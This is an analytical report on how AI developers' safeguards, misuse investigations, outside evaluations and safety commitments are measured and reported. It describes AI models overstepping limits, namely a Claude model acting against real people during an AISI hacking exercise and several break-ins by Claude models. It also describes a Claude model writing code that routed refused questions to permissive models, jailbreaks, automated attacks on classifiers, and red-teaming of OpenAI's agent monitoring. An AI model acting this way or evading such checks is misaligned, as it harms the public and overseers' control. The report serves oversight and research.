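Developers combine several safeguards because each sometimes fails. *Refusal training* teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Separate filters called *classifiers* check the user's messages and the model's replies, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. Account checks limit who can use a model, or who can use it with fewer restrictions. Developers also protect the model weights from theft.

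| Safeguard | Useful figures | How the figures can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Share of harmful requests refused, with and without jailbreaks; share of harmless ones refused | The developer may have trained the model on very similar requests |
| Classifiers | Share of harmful and of harmless requests blocked; share of all conversations covered | A classifier may do well on known attacks and badly on new ones |
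| Account checks | Applicants accepted and rejected; approved users later banned | Approved users can lose or sell their logins |
| Security for weights | Results of authorised attempts to break in; number of staff with access | Full details could help thieves, so a public summary may be vague |

Success rates for separate layers don't show how well the layers work together. Suppose refusal training and a classifier each stop 90% of dangerous requests. If their failures are independent, 1% of those requests get past both, but if both miss the same requests, 10% do. OpenAI's figure of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra covered only the model's own refusals, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining requests the other layers would have stopped.

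### What Fable 5's figures show

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has unusually strict classifiers. When they detect a question on certain dangerous topics, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. A jailbreak had prompted the order. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases.

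The 99% figure is encouraging for one technique, which Anthropic had already studied, but it is much weaker evidence about techniques that nobody has found yet. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A hundred blocked attempts from one account should be easy to notice, though, so a classifier protects better when someone also monitors the accounts.

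The 5% average covers large differences between users. A person planning a holiday will hardly ever trigger a fallback, while a microbiologist might do so every day. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted answers to Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted answers on about 15% of the tasks. They also lowered the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

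In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had cut fallbacks, in which a classifier diverts a user's question, by about 85% for biology in testing. Fewer fallbacks help students and doctors, but a company could get the same reduction by making its classifier more lenient. Readers therefore need to know whether the share of dangerous questions blocked also changed.

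The next version, Fable 5.1, came out in September. Anthropic reported that its safeguards blocked fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. Organisations that need the blocked abilities can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences or Cyber Verification Program for access to Mythos.

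Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that 133 million chats with contractors had run over eleven months without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reported this in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and considered it the most serious thing in the document, although most coverage had led with the risk of misalignment.

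The gap was probably less dangerous than a similar one in the public service would have been, because contractors are easier to identify than members of the public. But it shows why developers should report what share of conversations their classifiers cover. If a classifier covers 90% of conversations and stops 99% of the dangerous requests in them, it stops about 89% of all dangerous requests, assuming those requests are spread evenly across conversations.

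### Expert testing and bug bounties

Developers also offer *bug bounties*, which are rewards for outsiders who find a way past their safeguards. The Future of Life Institute counts bug bounties among its measures of risk assessment and credits Meta with a programme that covers catastrophic risks.

A statement that no tester got past the safeguards means little unless the report also gives the number of testers, their skill, the hours they spent and the size of the reward. Even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, because a safeguard that fails 1% of the time would block all 300 about one time in 20. Real attackers may also be more inventive than the testers.

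A comparison Anthropic published in October 2026 suggests that human testers can miss a great deal. The company ran bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September, then built an automated attacker and gave it the same eight questions against three generations of classifier. The automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

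This helps defence, because Anthropic can now test each new classifier in days. It also means the human entries understated how far an attacker could get. The 24 results are not fully independent, because the same eight questions appear three times, but 23 wins are too many to attribute to luck. Developers that rely on a bounty alone should be less confident in a clean result than they might have been a year ago.

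Safeguard figures also become outdated quickly. When Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it warned that their effectiveness might change as attackers and defenders adapted to each other. An older block rate therefore needs a date and, preferably, a newer figure beside it.

### Why safeguards don't hold once weights are public

Most of these protections depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and run it without the classifiers or account checks. The model's training to refuse requests is stored in the weights, but users can weaken or remove it with further training. The developer can't see this happen, ban the user or recall the copies.

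A refusal rate is poor evidence that a downloadable model is safe, because users can try to remove the refusals. The developer needs to show what the model can do after such an attempt. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data helps because the model can provide less of it, but a skilled user may be able to teach the model some of what is missing.

Other companies can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own model on its answers. This is called *distillation*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation can give the new model dangerous abilities in biology or cyberattack even when the copied answers contain little about either subject, and that the original safeguards don't transfer. Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to distillation, but the point about safeguards is sound,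 because the new model's developer decides which filters to run, if any.

### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company handles suspected misuse. Leads come from detection software, the company's enforcement staff, outside partners or public sources. Investigators then review the activity to determine what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who they are. The company bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its safeguards and, when relevant, informs governments or other companies.

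In one case from May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that might help develop a vaccine but could also make the virus more dangerous. The work was to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

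Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, helped take down the networks behind it and shared its findings with governments and affected AI companies. The operator returned within days and then changed the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer had presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

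Simply counting this as one successful disruption would have been misleading, and Anthropic deserves credit for describing what happened next. The case also suggests that developers could regularly publish how many banned operators return within, say, 90 days.

### Why most alarms are false

Misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 99% of malicious conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 100 million conversations, it would produce these results:

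| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 99,999 | 100,989 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,899,001 | 99,899,011 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |

There are about 100 false alarms for every real case, so a company that banned every flagged user would be wrong about 99% of the time. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, reviewing the batch would take more than 8,400 hours. A company that handled 100 million conversations a day would need over 1,000 full-time reviewers.

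Making the detector more sensitive would hardly help, because catching every malicious conversation would find only ten more cases and leave the number of false alarms unchanged. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would leave about ten false alarms for each real case.

Companies can also add a second, slower check. If it rejects 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the malicious conversations that the first check flagged, reviewers will receive about 1,000 harmless conversations and 940 malicious ones. However, the two checks together will miss about 60 malicious conversations, compared with ten for the first check alone.

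Investigators get fewer false alarms if they search where misuse is more common. With the same detector, a group in which 1 conversation in 1,000 is malicious would produce about one false alarm for each real case. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it called "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm. Targeted searches save effort, but they miss offenders elsewhere and put innocent scientists under suspicion because of where they work.

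Some misuse doesn't look malicious in any single conversation. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered a network of more than 20 dating apps that used Claude to pose as people looking for a partner. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who were told they were talking to humans. Anthropic could recognise the fraud only from the wider pattern, because the instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing app, and neither the deception nor the way the apps made money was visible within an exchange.

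### What the threat reports contain

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI regularly publish *threat reports*, which describe misuse they have found and usually stopped. Much of each report consists of case studies. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers the period from December 2025 to August 2026, with topics including cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation.

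Anthropic described five biology cases that were, to its knowledge, the first evidence any private company had published of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. In one, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on bird flu and its adaptation to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to the company's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The company estimated that these models had given mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The estimate is plausible given the models' abilities, but it rests on investigators' judgement, without a comparison group like the one in Hong and colleagues' trial.

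Anthropic's classifiers had much less effect on two projects involving toxins and venoms. This was by design, because Anthropic built them mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, while these researchers were studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. A high block rate applies only to the kinds of request the developer chose to block. Anthropic concluded that it should offer its models' most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, since a filter can't reliably tell what an expert intends.

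The reported damage was much greater in the cybercrime cases. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to release it. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. Separately, it collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

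Anthropic tries to judge uplift in such cases by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. The speed in this case is striking, but nobody can observe what the same criminals would have achieved that week without AI. The report therefore gives better evidence of how attackers used Claude than of how much it helped them.

Anthropic also found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of distillation. This may be because of strong safeguards, the models' shorter time on the market, or failures to detect misuse.

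Google investigates attacks on its customers as well as misuse of its own Gemini models, so it can find cases that involve other companies' AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it in a mass attack to bypass two-factor authentication, the extra login step after a password. Google worked with the software's maker to disclose the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

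The style of the code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score, led Google to infer that the criminals had used an AI model, though it didn't think they had used Gemini. The company whose model they used may never have noticed the misuse.

Influence operations look less dramatic. The same Google report found that actors from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were using AI to produce political material, but that none of the attempts Google had seen gave their campaigns "breakthrough capabilities". The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a likely Russian operation that had resumed after an earlier disruption. The operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models.

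In its February 2026 summary, OpenAI also said that offenders combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. The dating network also used several models. Claude held the conversations, while other companies' models created pictures and suggested replies for human workers, so no single developer could have seen the whole operation in its own records.

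### What the reports leave out

Published cases can't show whether misuse is increasing, because developers choose which ones to include. OpenAI described ten cases in June 2025 and eight in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), but this doesn't show that misuse fell. Anthropic says that it selected its most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical.

Google's reports suggest that attackers are using AI more, but they describe the trend mainly in words rather than numbers. In November 2025, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported a "new operational phase", in which attackers had begun using malicious software that calls on AI while it runs. By May 2026, Google was describing "industrial-scale" use. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) says the September edition reported more autonomous attacks in live operations. The title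 of the November 2026 edition says that such activity "crosses a significant threshold". Attackers' use of AI probably is growing, but these phrases don't show how much attacks have increased.

Anthropic has published data on 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that 67.3% of these accounts had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. This figure covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, so if Anthropic detects malicious code more easily than fraudulent emails, the share among all offenders is lower.

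The case studies don't give the number of conversations the company checked, the share of flags that reviewers confirmed or the number of malicious users who went unnoticed. As a result, a rise in confirmed cases from 50 to 100 could mean that misuse doubled or that the company hired more investigators.

The companies also have no common definition of a case. One might count every banned account, while another counts a network of 500 accounts once. If an operation uses models from three developers, all three might report it, and their combined total would count it three times. Anthropic included its biology cases without asserting that the scientists meant harm, so a company with a narrower definition of misuse might have left them out.

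### Reasons for secrecy

Users tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and they don't expect to find those conversations in a public report. Privacy also limits what a company can investigate. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service that didn't retain conversations, so Anthropic couldn't see their content. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 users have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. This gives investigators more evidence, but someone could steal the stored conversations.

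Publishing too much could also help offenders. If a company explains exactly what triggers a flag, offenders can avoid triggering it, and if the company admits that it rarely detects a certain kind of fraud, it may attract more fraud of that kind. In the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions, organisms and techniques, partly because identifying the scientists could have put them at risk.

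These are good reasons to withhold names, transcripts and detection methods, but not quarterly totals of flags reviewed, cases confirmed and accounts banned, or the typical time between the first suspicious conversation and the ban. Anthropic publishes totals for distillation, which directly harms its business. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. Distillation may be easier to count because it requires so many requests, but the example shows that a company can publish the scale of a problem without exposing ordinary users.

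Estimating how much misuse a company misses is harder but possible. Staff could plant 200 realistic malicious conversations among the real ones and count how many the monitors catch. A company worried about revealing a low detection rate could give the result to a government institute in confidence.

A company could also estimate how many offenders it misses by comparing two separate ways of finding them, such as its own software and tips from partners. Suppose the software finds 40 malicious networks, partners find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The software caught 12 of the partners' 30, which suggests that it catches about 40% of all networks, so the 40 it found would imply about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 58, which leaves about 42 that nobody found. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It works only if the two searches are independent.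 If both mainly find careless offenders, the true number missed will be higher.

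## Who checks what developers report?

Outsiders can check a developer's claims by testing the model themselves, reviewing the developer's evidence, or auditing whether the developer followed its own policy. Suppose a company announces that its new model can't help a novice make a virus. A tester would ask the model virology questions. A reviewer would read the company's results and judge whether they support the announcement. An auditor would find out whether the company ran the tests its safety framework promised and whether the right people approved the release. An auditor can't tell from compliance alone whether the model is safe, because a model may be harmless even if the company skipped half the promised tests, and a company can fully comply with a bad policy.

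| Check | What the outsider needs | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | A version without refusals or filters, enough time and computing power, and preferably the model's written reasoning | Britain's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, SecureBio, METR, Irregular |
| Reviewing the evidence | Unredacted reports, test logs and staff who will answer questions | METR |
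| Auditing compliance | Dated records of tests and decisions, and interviews with the people who made them | So far, mainly the developers themselves |

### Testing the model directly

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards that protect Fable 5. During the exercise, the model acted against real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August, eleven weeks before Anthropic published its analysis. As a government body, the institute doesn't depend on Anthropic for its budget, but it does need Anthropic to supply the model without safeguards.

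The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with the British institute on the assessment of Kimi K3. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for biological risks before OpenAI released them.

An evaluator without early access has to test the public product. Its filters can hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may prevent the evaluator from running enough tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for evaluators.

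| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | *Black-box*: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the replies | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | *Grey-box*: the evaluator also sees some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A model that is significantly more capable than the last |
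| AL3 | *White-box*: the evaluator can examine all of the model's internal workings and retrain it | Comprehensive | A sudden large advance, or a release that depends on the result |

Grey-box access helps because some dangerous behaviour is rare. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer one time in 1,000, an evaluator who asks the question 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers can read the 1-in-1,000 figure directly. White-box access lets the evaluator retrain the model, which shows what a thief could do with stolen weights.

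Black-box access can still be useful if the developer supplies a helpful-only model and turns off the filters. Seeing the model's chain of thought can also help evaluators tell whether the model was unable to do a task or deliberately held back.

Time can matter as much as access. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators' time with a model before release ranged from none to more than 20 working days. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week may be enough for automated tests, but Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial took eight weeks. Evaluators who want to run such a trial before release would therefore need access much earlier than developers usually give it.

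Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator could leak commercial secrets, use an unprotected model for an attack, or accidentally carry knowledge from one company to another. Even a model's next-word probabilities can help someone infer its size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods other industries use, such as temporary accounts, records of everything an auditor opens, and rooms where visitors read documents under supervision.

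Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. An evaluator that holds secrets from several developers would be a more attractive target than one that holds none, so evaluators with better access also need better security.

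### What makes an evaluator independent

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations in its AEF-1 standard. One condition is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't specify which kind of access is sufficient for which purpose.

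SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard:

| Subject | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access | It asks for a version close to the one the developer will release and for another without safeguards. If its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report. |
| Money | It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts nothing from others. Payment never depends on the result, and SecureBio discloses it. |
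| Control | It chooses the methods and writes its own conclusions. |
| Redaction | Developers can identify confidential business information before publication but can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. |

These rules prevent the most obvious abuses, such as a company offering a bonus for a good result or deleting a bad one. But even with a fixed fee, an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid offending the company. Disclosure lets readers take this incentive into account but doesn't remove it. Evaluators would be more independent if a government or a shared industry fund paid them and assigned them to companies.

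### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In 2026, METR published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The reviews cover misalignment and the speed of AI research rather than misuse, so they provide almost no evidence about whether Claude's filters would stop someone from making a weapon. They do show how an outsider can change their view after seeing private evidence.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR assessed both the original report and a revised version that Anthropic sent three weeks later.

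In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had cited a small staff survey with loosely worded answer options, and had counted one missing answer as "no". It had also overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it. METR was reassured by other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

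According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, but only summarized this evidence in that report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out. Anthropic's July promise to mark every redaction doesn't help readers in such cases, because no passage was deleted.

Anthropic's August report contained a longer argument about misalignment. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to cause harm unnoticed, that the misalignment it knew about would do little damage, that its tests were very unlikely to have missed severe and widespread misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway. The report also included Claude's review of the argument, which can't replace a review by an independent reader.

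METR published its response on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

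This makes METR's agreement less reassuring than it first appears. The argument that a model is safe because it is weak no longer holds once a stronger model replaces it. Anthropic would then need to show that its monitoring works or that its training has made the model trustworthy, and METR found the evidence for both lacking.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, and these led METR to judge the company's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could assess what Anthropic had written about its monitoring but could not try to evade the monitoring themselves.

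### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR had much better access for its next assessment. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

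METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index combining scores from many tests, which showed progress 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

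METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast (the original speed of 1, plus 0.8 for AI's share of the extra speed). Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling in the speed of progress that AI is plausibly responsible for. METR's best guess is therefore just below that threshold, but the uncertainty is easily large enough for the true figure to be above it.

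A separate review from the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), looked at Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report gave different impressions of how much AI had sped up the company's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared them using METR's account. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated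 from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately describes 1.97, but a reader could take it to mean 1.3. The difference matters because the threshold is 2. The sentence Anthropic left out was therefore the one most relevant to whether it had crossed that threshold.

Readers can't check METR's own conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it intended to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were improving.

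Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a rival could use details of what makes research faster. Redaction mattered much less in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside a company might operate without its control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it identifies, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The contrast suggests that outside reviewers can publish more when the evidence has less commercial value.

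Preparing for an outside review can also expose mistakes before the reviewer finds anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August the company found the fourth break-in by a Claude model only because it was gathering records to share with METR.

### Who controls publication

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's entire October review but did not use it. METR reported that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of the conclusions changed. But a veto can distort the record even if companies seldom use it. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and companies veto two of the critical ones. Readers may never learn that those two existed, and would then conclude that 75% of the reviews were favourable, when the true figure is 60%.

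Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the six METR staff can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

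Anthropic made a real concession by giving up the veto. It can still redact a considerable amount, as the November assessment showed, but METR can at least tell readers that Anthropic made redactions and whether the missing evidence affected METR's findings.

Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR's team now works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, so it depends on the company for its working conditions. Such dependence is hard to avoid because nobody can examine a company's internal systems without its cooperation.

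Personal ties are another problem in such a small field. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict checked the person's work, and METR disclosed the matter.

METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This pressure may be modest for now, because a developer that cut METR off would attract bad publicity. But an evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to soften its criticism, and readers can't tell when it has done so. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all worked with METR and given it access and tokens, so a dispute with one may worry the others.

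### Whether anyone audits compliance

Auditors answer narrower questions than safety reviewers do, and often easier ones. For example, OpenAI continued some of GPT-6 Astra's development in August. Whether this broke its framework depended partly on whether it had already specified adequate safeguards. An auditor with access to dated internal documents could probably settle that in an afternoon, without using the model.

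Few outsiders have had the chance to audit whether a developer followed its own framework. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, lists three purposes for third-party assessments: confirming safety claims, adding independent methods and supplementing the developer's expertise. It does not list checking compliance with the developer's framework. METR did part of such an audit when it examined whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. It had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

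New laws will require some audits, but the voluntary promises leave companies more choice. Anthropic says that under a pledge it signed at the White House, companies will work with outside "auditors or evaluators". A company might therefore satisfy the pledge by having outsiders test its models, without anyone inspecting its decisions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A reviewer also needs employees who feel free to talk. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

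The researchers gave their account in a letter on 8 October. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers also feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

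OpenAI rejected this the next day. It said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the information.

*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises further details that The Wall Street Journal reported on 22 October. OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

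Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share or which app to use, and a company has a legitimate interest in keeping a record of what employees share with outsiders. But a company could also enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose contacts embarrass it. OpenAI hasn't published what the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

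The dismissals may affect outside reviews whatever the reason for them, because employees who don't know why three colleagues were fired may avoid volunteering anything to an evaluator. Interviews were an important part of METR's work at Anthropic. Evaluators still had some access to OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks that summer attacking the company's system for monitoring its AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR it had fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR hadn't verified the fixes.

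By late October, OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. These could specify which staff may speak to the assessors, through which channels and about what, so that employees would know the rules beforehand.

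## Have developers kept their commitments?

Most judgements about whether companies have kept their promises come from researchers who score what the companies publish. Only some of these scores measure whether a company did what it promised.

### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

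One indicator is whether a company published the results of its adversarial testing, which the companies had promised to include in their public reports. Wang and colleagues searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, and two of them scored the evidence independently. Amazon's technical report on its Nova models described red-teaming by people and by software, inside and outside the company, but gave no results, so Amazon got a 0. Anthropic got a 1 because it had published results for Claude 3.5. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so Amazon could have raised its total from 66.7% to 70% by publishing results it presumably already had.

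Amazon's 0 for public reporting is good evidence that it broke its promise, because the promise was to publish. The other seven commitments don't require publication. One of them is to protect model weights, on which the companies averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored 0. A company that protects its weights well but keeps its methods secret gets the same 0 as one that barely protects them. The 17% average therefore shows that companies disclose little about their security, but not whether that security is poor.

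All sixteen companies publicly described what their models could do, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations. Some of the other eleven had a reason not to, since the commitments cover only very capable new models and several signatories mainly sell software or services built on AI.

The graders also had to make many judgement calls. The two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled those scores by discussion. Anthropic got four points for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures because it made no models that produce them. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 80% to 77%. In a preprint of the paper, Palantir gets full marks for protecting model weights in one table but zero in the text, and that difference alone moves the average from 17% to 23%.

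A yes-or-no score can also hide how weakly a company carried out a promise. The companies had agreed to reward outsiders who found faults in their AI systems. In 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, and that Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's excluded jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues, using evidence from up to five months later, gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks for this commitment. OpenAI may have widened its programme by then, but the promise was also vague enough that a narrow programme could satisfy it.

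Transformer also reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the White House text specifically mentions. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-replication. This partly addresses the concern, since a model that can't break into computers would be less able to spread, but Meta had promised to test for self-replication itself.

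### Missing and late documents

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog organisation, reviewed the sixteen original signatories that month and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic.

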